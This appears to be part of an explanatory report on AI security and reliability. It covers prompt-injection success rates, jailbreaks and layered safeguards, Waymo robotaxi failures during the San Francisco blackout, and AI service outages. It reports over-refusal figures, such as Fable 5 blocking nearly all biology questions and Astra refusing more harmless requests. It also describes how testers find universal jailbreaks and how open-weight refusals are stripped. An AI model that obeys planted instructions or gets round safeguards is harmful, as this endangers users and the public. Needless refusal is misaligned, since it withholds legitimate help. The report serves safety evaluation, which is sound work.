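The argument that the risk is manageable is based on how much harder agents have become to hijack. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which agents built on GPT-4 followed planted orders 24% to 47% of the time. In a different test, GPT-5.2 followed 0.2% of them. Because the tests differ and attackers have moved on to methods such as forged facts, the true improvement is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, criminals now have to work harder for each success, and some will make more money from ordinary phishing.

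Rough arithmetic helps reconcile the two views. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that reads 1,000 random web pages a day would meet a page with planted instructions about once every four months. If it obeyed 1.1% of them, it would do so about once in 30 years, and most of the instructions are harmless. But an attacker might choose one company and send its agent 100 carefully written emails. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance that at least one would succeed is 39%. With 1,000 emails, it is over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company might notice the emails, but repeated attempts clearly raise the attacker's chance of success.

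The risk is therefore already tolerable for an agent that can only summarize public pages. The operator of an agent that handles payments or confidential files should assume that an attack will eventually succeed, and limit the agent's permissions so that the company can bear the loss.

If the weakness is permanent, defenders can use it too. The security company Tracebit put decoy passwords into a simulated corporate network and attached text designed to trigger the safety training of any AI agent that read them. It then had agents built on five leading models try to break in, in 152 runs with and without the text. The agents achieved at least one of their goals in 91% of runs without the text and 15% of runs with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control of the network's account in 93% of its runs without the text and in none of its runs with it.

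This gives people some control over someone else's AI system when it attacks them. It may not work on every agent, though. Tracebit hasn't tested models with their safety training removed, and a criminal could choose one of those. Training agents to ignore planted text could also teach them to ignore Tracebit's.

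## Safety filters on chatbots and the effort needed to defeat them

The person who attacks a chatbot's safety filters is its user, whereas someone who plants text for an AI agent is usually a stranger to the agent's user. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a biological weapon. British government testers have jailbroken every system whose safeguards they have reported on, but the best-defended systems now take them hours rather than minutes on some subjects.

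### Refusals, classifiers and account bans

The first layer of protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The model may still comply with a harmful request unlike those in its training data.

Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow. The company can change the rules and retrain a classifier without retraining the chatbot.

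OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a safety filter with several stages. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, then examines those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. In the two more capable versions of GPT-5.6, another classifier monitors activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If this classifier detects signs of upcoming harmful text, the system pauses the answer until a second check clears or blocks it.

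The AI shop's supervisor added little protection because the same tricks fooled both agents. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

In one OpenAI test, the blocking system cut the share of hacking tasks that a jailbroken model solved from 83.0% to 10.0%. The company had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks, and it tested the best one. The jailbreak itself hardly impaired the model's work, since the model solved 83.6% of the tasks without it. After further repairs, the jailbroken model solved none of the tasks, though that result covers only this one attack.

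Some misuse becomes visible only over many conversations, so OpenAI looks for patterns in each account's activity and can move a suspicious account to stricter filters or ban it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses a wider range of hacking questions from accounts that seem risky, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Researchers who pass identity or background checks can apply for looser filters, but some monitoring and blocks remain.

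When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added another way to handle requests that a classifier flags as risky. The system visibly switches to a less capable Claude Opus model, which answers instead. After a false alarm, the user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none, which made it easier for Anthropic to start with very broad filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

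An update in August cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms and lab results, but the system still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research, and warns people doing cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches too. The company checked that the narrower filter still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement has no figures on how well the filter resists jailbreaks.

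### Why testers count hours

Some jailbreaks produce a single bad answer and then stop working, but a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) team that simulates attacks on AI systems, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information.

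Universal jailbreaks matter most because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that a hacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model to gain much from using it. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the work would become slow and expensive, and the hacker's account would attract attention.

A pass-or-fail test can't separate good safeguards from bad ones if every system eventually fails, so testers also record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Safes get similar ratings, based on how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools.

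The time needed to defeat a chatbot's safety filters depends heavily on the attacker and the help they have. A novice would probably need far longer than an expert to find a jailbreak, but hardly any time to use one that an expert had posted online. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, replacing some of the expert's time with computing.

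### What the British testers found

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time needed to defeat a chatbot's safety filters rose sharply in at least one comparison. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert got past the first system's filters in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI doesn't name the systems, and two systems aren't enough to establish an industry-wide trend. AISI also measured only whether the models complied, so the test doesn't show whether a novice could have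 used the answers.

As with planted-text attacks, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI concludes that safeguards improve mainly when companies put effort and money into them.

Later results don't show the time continuing to rise. In May 2026 a New York Times profile, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In July OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as searching software for flaws, without noticeably reducing the model's capabilities.

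These figures aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology. Safeguards against hacking have been weaker, and in the GPT-5.6 tests AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning, see OpenAI's exact rules and learn at once which classifiers it had triggered. Real attackers would have none of this information. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

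In OpenAI's tests on fixed collections of known jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3% of those asking for high-risk biological help, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For hacking, the figure rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. As with KataGo, though, resisting known attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones.

Tests with new attacks were also encouraging. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, which required the model to remain good at the task. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and then added defenses against them. However, OpenAI's account of the outside tests of Astra's safeguards doesn't mention one by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round.

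AISI can test models before release only if companies agree. In September 2026, reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review finished. The following month, Britain's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The announcement didn't name all the models.

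### Anthropic's classifier trials

In Anthropic's first trial of its classifiers, 183 outside testers spent over 3,000 hours in two months attacking a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*. To succeed, a tester had to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Nobody did, though a tester who got answers to only some of the questions would also have counted as failing.

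Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The refusals weaken the result, because blocking more requests makes any filter harder to beat. A chatbot that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, but nobody would use it.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. A summary of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4%, or about 440, succeeded with them. The new version's refusal rate for harmless requests was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, which was not a statistically significant difference in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It raised computing costs by 23.7%. But the test used a fixed set of prompts, so it didn't measure how well the classifiers block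 people who adapt their attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's next design, which needs much less computation. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more computationally intensive ones. The design also uses probes, very simple classifiers that work from the main model's activations. With these changes, the classifiers use one-fortieth as much computation as Anthropic's baseline, a classifier that evaluates whole exchanges. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

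Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

Testers in Anthropic's trials spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts needed about seven hours to find one. Anthropic's totals combine the work of many people, but testers in the first trial still spent an average of about 16 hours each, more than twice AISI's figure. The difference probably comes from the testers' skill, the version they attacked and what counted as success. Anthropic's trials are good evidence that classifiers stop most people who try for a day or two, but AISI's results show that a small expert team can succeed.

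### Well-defended and neglected subjects

Companies have concentrated on protecting against biological weapons, and protection against other misuse is much weaker. A classifier trained to detect questions about pathogens does not stop a request for help with fraud. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, in one comparison, a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours and one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. AISI also found that models sometimes answered forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

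Some subjects are also harder to defend because the same knowledge has many legitimate uses. A programmer trying to repair a security flaw and a criminal trying to exploit it both need to find it first. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, thezvi argues that this overlap was behind a jailbreak of Claude Fable. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of risky cases in a deliberately difficult biology test but only 80.6% in the equivalent cybersecurity test.

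Stricter filters also refuse more legitimate work. SecureBio, an outside group, tested GPT-6 Astra and found that the model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for the earlier model. None of the requests used a jailbreak, so the test is a better measure of how the filter treats honest biologists than of how it handles determined attackers.

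### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers and account bans work because a hosted model runs on machines that the developer controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers and remove its trained refusals with little effort. The developer has no account to ban and can't fix weaknesses in copies that people already have. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones.

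Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this approach removed dangerous abilities from open-weight models that work with proteins while sparing useful ones. However, someone who trained such a model further might restore the dangerous abilities.

Safeguards on hosted models can still give defenders time, because the strongest models are usually hosted and open-weight ones take months to catch up. In 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments and companies now have less time to repair software and prepare other defenses.

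### Who finds it harder

Improved filters mainly hinder people with little expertise who want help with biological weapons from a well-defended hosted model. They are less likely to find a jailbreak themselves, and a published one may stop working once the developer learns of it. Skilled teams can still bypass the filters, particularly for help with hacking. An attacker can also look for the least protected product that is capable enough for the task. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to defeat.

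A criminal who jailbroke a model now would gain far more than in 2024, and so would have reason to spend more than seven hours trying. In early 2024, AI models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders and AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a criminal could do the same through ChatGPT.

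## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, began to block streets in San Francisco. The cause was a power failure, not an attack. Traffic lights had gone dark across much of the city, and the cars, fragile in this unusual situation, sent so many requests for help that the remote staff they relied on fell behind.

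### From the fire to the end of service

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). The outages began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first few hours. The company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote staff rose well above normal and responses slowed, so some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

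Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots. The streets didn't clear at once because Waymo let riders finish their trips, and empty cars had to return through heavy traffic and dark signals. The city received the most reports of robotaxi trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

### What a car does at a dark traffic light

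Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo programs its cars to do the same. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

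The same post says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This shows they could usually cross a dark signal, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because a car that waited ten minutes for permission and then drove on may also count as a successful crossing.

Software on board the car, not remote assistants, steers and brakes, so the car doesn't need a distant data center for every decision as a chatbot does. An assistant answers a question or suggests a path, which the software can reject. In a letter that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published, Waymo says an exchange normally takes seconds, after which the assistant returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car. The car resolves most of its questions itself before anyone answers.

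According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 of the fleet's 3,000 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police.

The number of available assistants affected delays in the blackout far more than their location did, though city and federal politicians have criticized the use of staff in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an overseas assistant, compared with 150 for one in the United States. That extra tenth of a second can't explain why some cars were stuck for many minutes.

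Other companies use remote staff too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers seven developers of self-driving vehicles, all of which refused to say how often their staff step in. Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. Its assistants therefore couldn't simply drive a stuck car out of an intersection.

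Remote human assistants can also make mistakes. According to the senator's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car's software can reject bad advice, but that didn't prevent the violation.

### How a small overload becomes a long wait

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived that evening or how many assistants were free to answer them, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose ten assistants are available for San Francisco's dark signals and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, the assistants keep up, apart from short waits when several arrive together. If 25 arrive, five more cars join the queue every minute. A car that sends a request *t* minutes after the surge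 begins has to wait about

(requests per minute − 20) × *t* / 20 minutes.

| Requests per minute | Wait after 10 minutes | Wait after 20 minutes | Wait after 40 minutes | Cars waiting after 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Usually short | Usually short | Usually short | Few |
| 22 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 80 |
| 25 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 30 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |

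Increasing requests from 18 to 25 a minute, a rise of less than 40%, lengthens the wait from seconds to ten minutes. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fell to 15 a minute after 40 minutes, the assistants would need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

A real queue would behave somewhat differently. A car that is waiting for an answer doesn't go on to send requests from other intersections, which limits the backlog, and some cars find a way forward without an answer. But a stopped car also holds up the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis, which may then need help too. In KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, said that the cars sometimes travel in a long line and that "the rest turn into paperweights" when the first one doesn't know what to do.

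Staffing based on normal demand fails in a blackout because the requests for help aren't independent. On an ordinary day, one car may need help with a badly parked truck and another with a construction cone, and the total stays fairly steady. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same problem at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

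### Blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses

At a hearing on January 9, 2026, Waymo declined to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It had claimed the data were confidential. Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the outage area. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

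The county transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later city hearing, but many cars stopped more than once. The figure also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, some of which involved cars parked out of the way of traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency, which runs the city's buses, filed it on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency departments. The agency found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers were considerably higher, because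 staff responding to the emergency had more urgent work than filing reports.

Three incidents directly affected the fire department:

- Firefighters sent to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown. A dispatcher who called the company was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

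The first of these happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the overloaded assistants can't account for all the trouble. Waymo's dedicated phone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city's 911 operators were already handling about 40% more calls than usual that day.

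The line had already failed during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Mayor Daniel Lurie stepped in again during the blackout. Two days later he told reporters that he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to get its cars "off the road immediately," and that Waymo had complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, also reports that Waymo stopped because Lurie demanded it.

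The text messages make it less clear what caused the halt. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained them for an article that Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Lurie's first text, at 5:46 p.m., was about the blocked fire engine, and Waymo suspended service about nine minutes later. The messages don't show when the phone call took place, and Waymo attributed the decision in its filing to conditions on the streets. At 8:24 p.m. co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told Lurie that all the reported locations were clear, but he still had to ask whether the cars were off the roads completely. His request may have sped up the halt, but he had no power to order one, because state agencies regulate robotaxis.

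### Software changes after the blackout

Waymo has focused on reducing the number of requests. By the end of January 2026, staff could mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information, so they ask for fewer confirmations. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise, so they can act sooner. In the illustration above, cutting requests from 25 a minute to 19 would stop the queue from growing without adding assistants.

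William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the traffic jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra human check. But a car that crosses a dark intersection without confirmation loses whatever protection the check provided. Waymo's filing contains no test results showing how the new software balances the risk of blocking traffic against the risk of crossing unsafely.

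Waymo apologized at a city hearing on March 2. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, admitted that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds required by a recent state law and called for a workforce that could expand in emergencies.

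### July 4 and other unusual days

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the event's only parking area, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped buses behind them. Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and that some cars had run out of battery while idling, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) also cites unexpected road closures. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to remove some of the cars, and Entrepreneur reports that people were stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours.

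In both events, an unusual situation stopped many cars at once, and too few people were nearby to move them quickly. But these accounts don't show that requests overwhelmed the remote assistants on July 4, and even an instant answer can't recharge a battery or open a closed road. Software that recognizes blackouts wouldn't have helped that day either. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, though most could follow a police officer's directions.

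Other failures came from too little caution. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, and the department said the earlier corrections hadn't solved the problem. Later in November, several Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

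A simple rule such as "when in doubt, stop" or "when in doubt, keep going" would therefore not fix the cars. The software has to recognize which kind of situation it is in, and its developers can't list every kind in advance. They can learn from each failure, as Waymo did after the blackout, but the next failure may be of a different kind.

Waymo also faces such events more often than any one city does. If each of the 15 metropolitan areas where it operates had one serious disruption a year, the company would face one every three or four weeks. A federal regulator made a similar point in a July letter quoted by Entrepreneur, which objected to calling emergency scenes "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too unusual to plan for.

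### People who stop the cars on purpose

Strangers can easily stop a car that halts when its software can't find a safe way forward. In 2023, activists calling themselves Safe Street Rebel immobilized robotaxis from Waymo and its then competitor Cruise in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. This simple form of manipulation gave the cars' sensors input that the cars weren't prepared to handle while driving.

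In a more serious case in February 2024, people at a street celebration in the city's Chinatown set a Waymo car on fire. Fire would have destroyed any car, so the incident is little evidence of a weakness in the AI, though a human driver might have turned around on seeing the crowd or talked to the people in it. These cases show that people can obstruct robotaxis, but not how often they do.

Police sometimes need to slow the cars down too. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to force it to slow.

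It is harder for emergency crews to move a stopped robotaxi than for a prankster to stop one. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If Waymo's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it so that a firefighter can. Police in Austin, Texas, have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call support, according to GSMinfo. The same article cites an estimate by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, that each delay takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

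### Fewer crashes, but a narrow measure

Waymo's crash record is much better than its record in emergencies. In its February 2026 letter, the company reported that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By November it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These comparisons are Waymo's own, but ABC15's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* reports an outside analysis of federal data that found a smaller but still large advantage in Phoenix. Robotaxis there had 0.47 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.24 for human drivers.

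In February, Waymo's cars were driving four million miles a week. If the Phoenix difference held everywhere, they would have about three fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers over that distance, a benefit large enough to outweigh many traffic jams.

Raw crash counts can overstate the danger of robotaxis. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, but it also had more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Of the 186 crashes reported there so far in 2026, more than 80% caused no apparent injuries, and 82 happened while the Waymo car was stopped. Experts told the newspaper that it remains difficult to compare driverless cars with human drivers because the data come from limited operating conditions.

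Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm from the blackout. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by 40 minutes and the patient gets worse, that harm doesn't appear in any crash report. Average crash rates are a poor guide to rare events, too. Human drivers make more mistakes on an ordinary day, but they rarely all make the same one at once, whereas hundreds of robotaxis can fail together because they run the same software and call the same support staff.

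San Francisco's main worry is a major earthquake, which could cut power and communications at the same time and leave stopped robotaxis on evacuation routes. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

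## AI services when data centers fail

Unlike a robotaxi, a chatbot usually can't work without a distant data center. Each answer depends on many separate parts working, and short failures are common. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days in mid-2026, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Anthropic's claude.ai 99.4%. That works out to about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for claude.ai.

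In March of that year, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf. In September, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceX's chatbot Grok all had outages on the same morning.

### What one request needs

When someone uses ChatGPT, their device first looks up the service's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). In October 2025, a software defect at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, left an important DNS entry blank. The fault spread through other AWS services for more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, as Tauschek (2026) recounts in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

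OpenAI's routing software has to find computers with room for each request. According to OpenAI (2026), a settings change on July 14, 2026, sent far more traffic than intended to a small part of the company's capacity, and some people couldn't open ChatGPT on the web for about 40 minutes. Another outage began nine days later, when routine maintenance on a supplier's network spread to more equipment than planned and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. After service first recovered, the supplier's automatic defense against malicious floods of traffic switched on and caused a second wave of failures. OpenAI took almost seven hours to get everything working again.

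AI services also depend on the systems that log users in. On July 25, OpenAI installed a configuration that didn't match the version of an internal service involved in logins. ChatGPT, the programming assistant Codex and the company's service for software developers began to fail. Engineers undid the change within 51 minutes, but a bug let an automated program reinstall the configuration about an hour and a half later, according to OpenAI.

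Large services run in several regions so that if one fails, another can take over. This requires spare capacity and a reliable way to move traffic. On July 19, OpenAI lost a copy of an identity database in one region during maintenance. The remaining copies there couldn't handle the load, and the automatic system moved too little traffic elsewhere. OpenAI reports that engineers began moving traffic by hand after 38 minutes and restored normal service 19 minutes later.

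A large model runs on many chips at once, so it depends on the network between them. In March 2026, a slowdown in Anthropic's internal network caused errors in two Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), the remedy was to move the work to healthy infrastructure. The incident stayed open for almost ten hours.

AI chips need electricity and cooling. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney) describes dozens of temporary gas turbines that power SpaceX's growing group of data centers in the Memphis area. One of these data centers, Colossus 2, opened in January 2026 but did not join the public grid until around December 1, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). Cooling equipment is a weak point because much of it is outdoors. Losing some of the chillers can take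 a whole data center offline, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

People have to find and repair the faults. Engineers had to reverse a change or redirect traffic in all four of OpenAI's July outages, none of which began with a broken chip or a mistake by the model. An outage can also slow the repair by disabling the staff's own tools, as happened in 2021 when a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's parent company, Meta, from the internet.

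### Why three copies can fail together

Operators usually protect a service by keeping copies of it in different places. AWS divides its data centers into 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*. Availability zones are separate groups of data centers meant to fail independently. The zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometers of each other. At that distance a signal takes only about a millisecond to travel there and back, so computers in different zones can keep their data synchronized.

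This works well against ordinary faults. When one Tokyo zone had connection problems, AWS told customers they could start new servers in the other two.

Suppose each of three zones is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one millionth, which is 32 seconds a year. Now suppose instead that a tenth of each zone's downtime comes from a single fault that stops all the zones at once. They are then all down for about 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. For *n* zones, the share of time with everything down is

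*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *s* is the share of time the common fault is present, and *q* is the chance that a given zone is down when the fault is absent.

| Number of zones | All down, independent failures | All down, with a shared fault 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |
| 2 | 53 minutes a year | 9.5 hours a year |
| 3 | 32 seconds a year | 8.8 hours a year |
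| 4 | 0.3 seconds a year | 8.8 hours a year |

When a single fault can take down every zone at once, adding a third and fourth zone barely improves availability. Halving the frequency of that fault would improve it more than building any number of extra zones.

Shared faults, or common-cause failures, are often software mistakes. On June 2, 2026, an internal OpenAI service repeatedly opened new connections to a component used by several products, exhausting their shared capacity. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, responses to developers' requests were delayed, and Codex wrongly blocked users for exceeding usage limits. OpenAI took more than two hours to fully restore service.

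Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In June 2025 a faulty update at Google Cloud spread around the world within seconds. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, then lost several of its services for almost two and a half hours because one of its storage systems relied on an outside supplier that failed in the same incident. Tauschek describes another failure that November, when Cloudflare sent the same oversized file to all its machines around the world.

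### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Soon afterward, a drone damaged another in Bahrain when it came down nearby. Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli attacks. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to protect against intruders, but no protection against aircraft. Kahn reports that this was probably the first time anyone had deliberately targeted data centers with air strikes in a war.

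AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit one data center and started a fire. The local fire department shut off both the site's main power and its backup generators, The Stack reported. Another of the region's three zones lost power, and the third had connection problems. By the next day, customers couldn't start new servers anywhere in the UAE region, and two main AWS services for storing files and data had high error rates, according to TahawulTech. AWS said then that servers already running in the third zone should not be affected, but its September update listed all three zones as affected.

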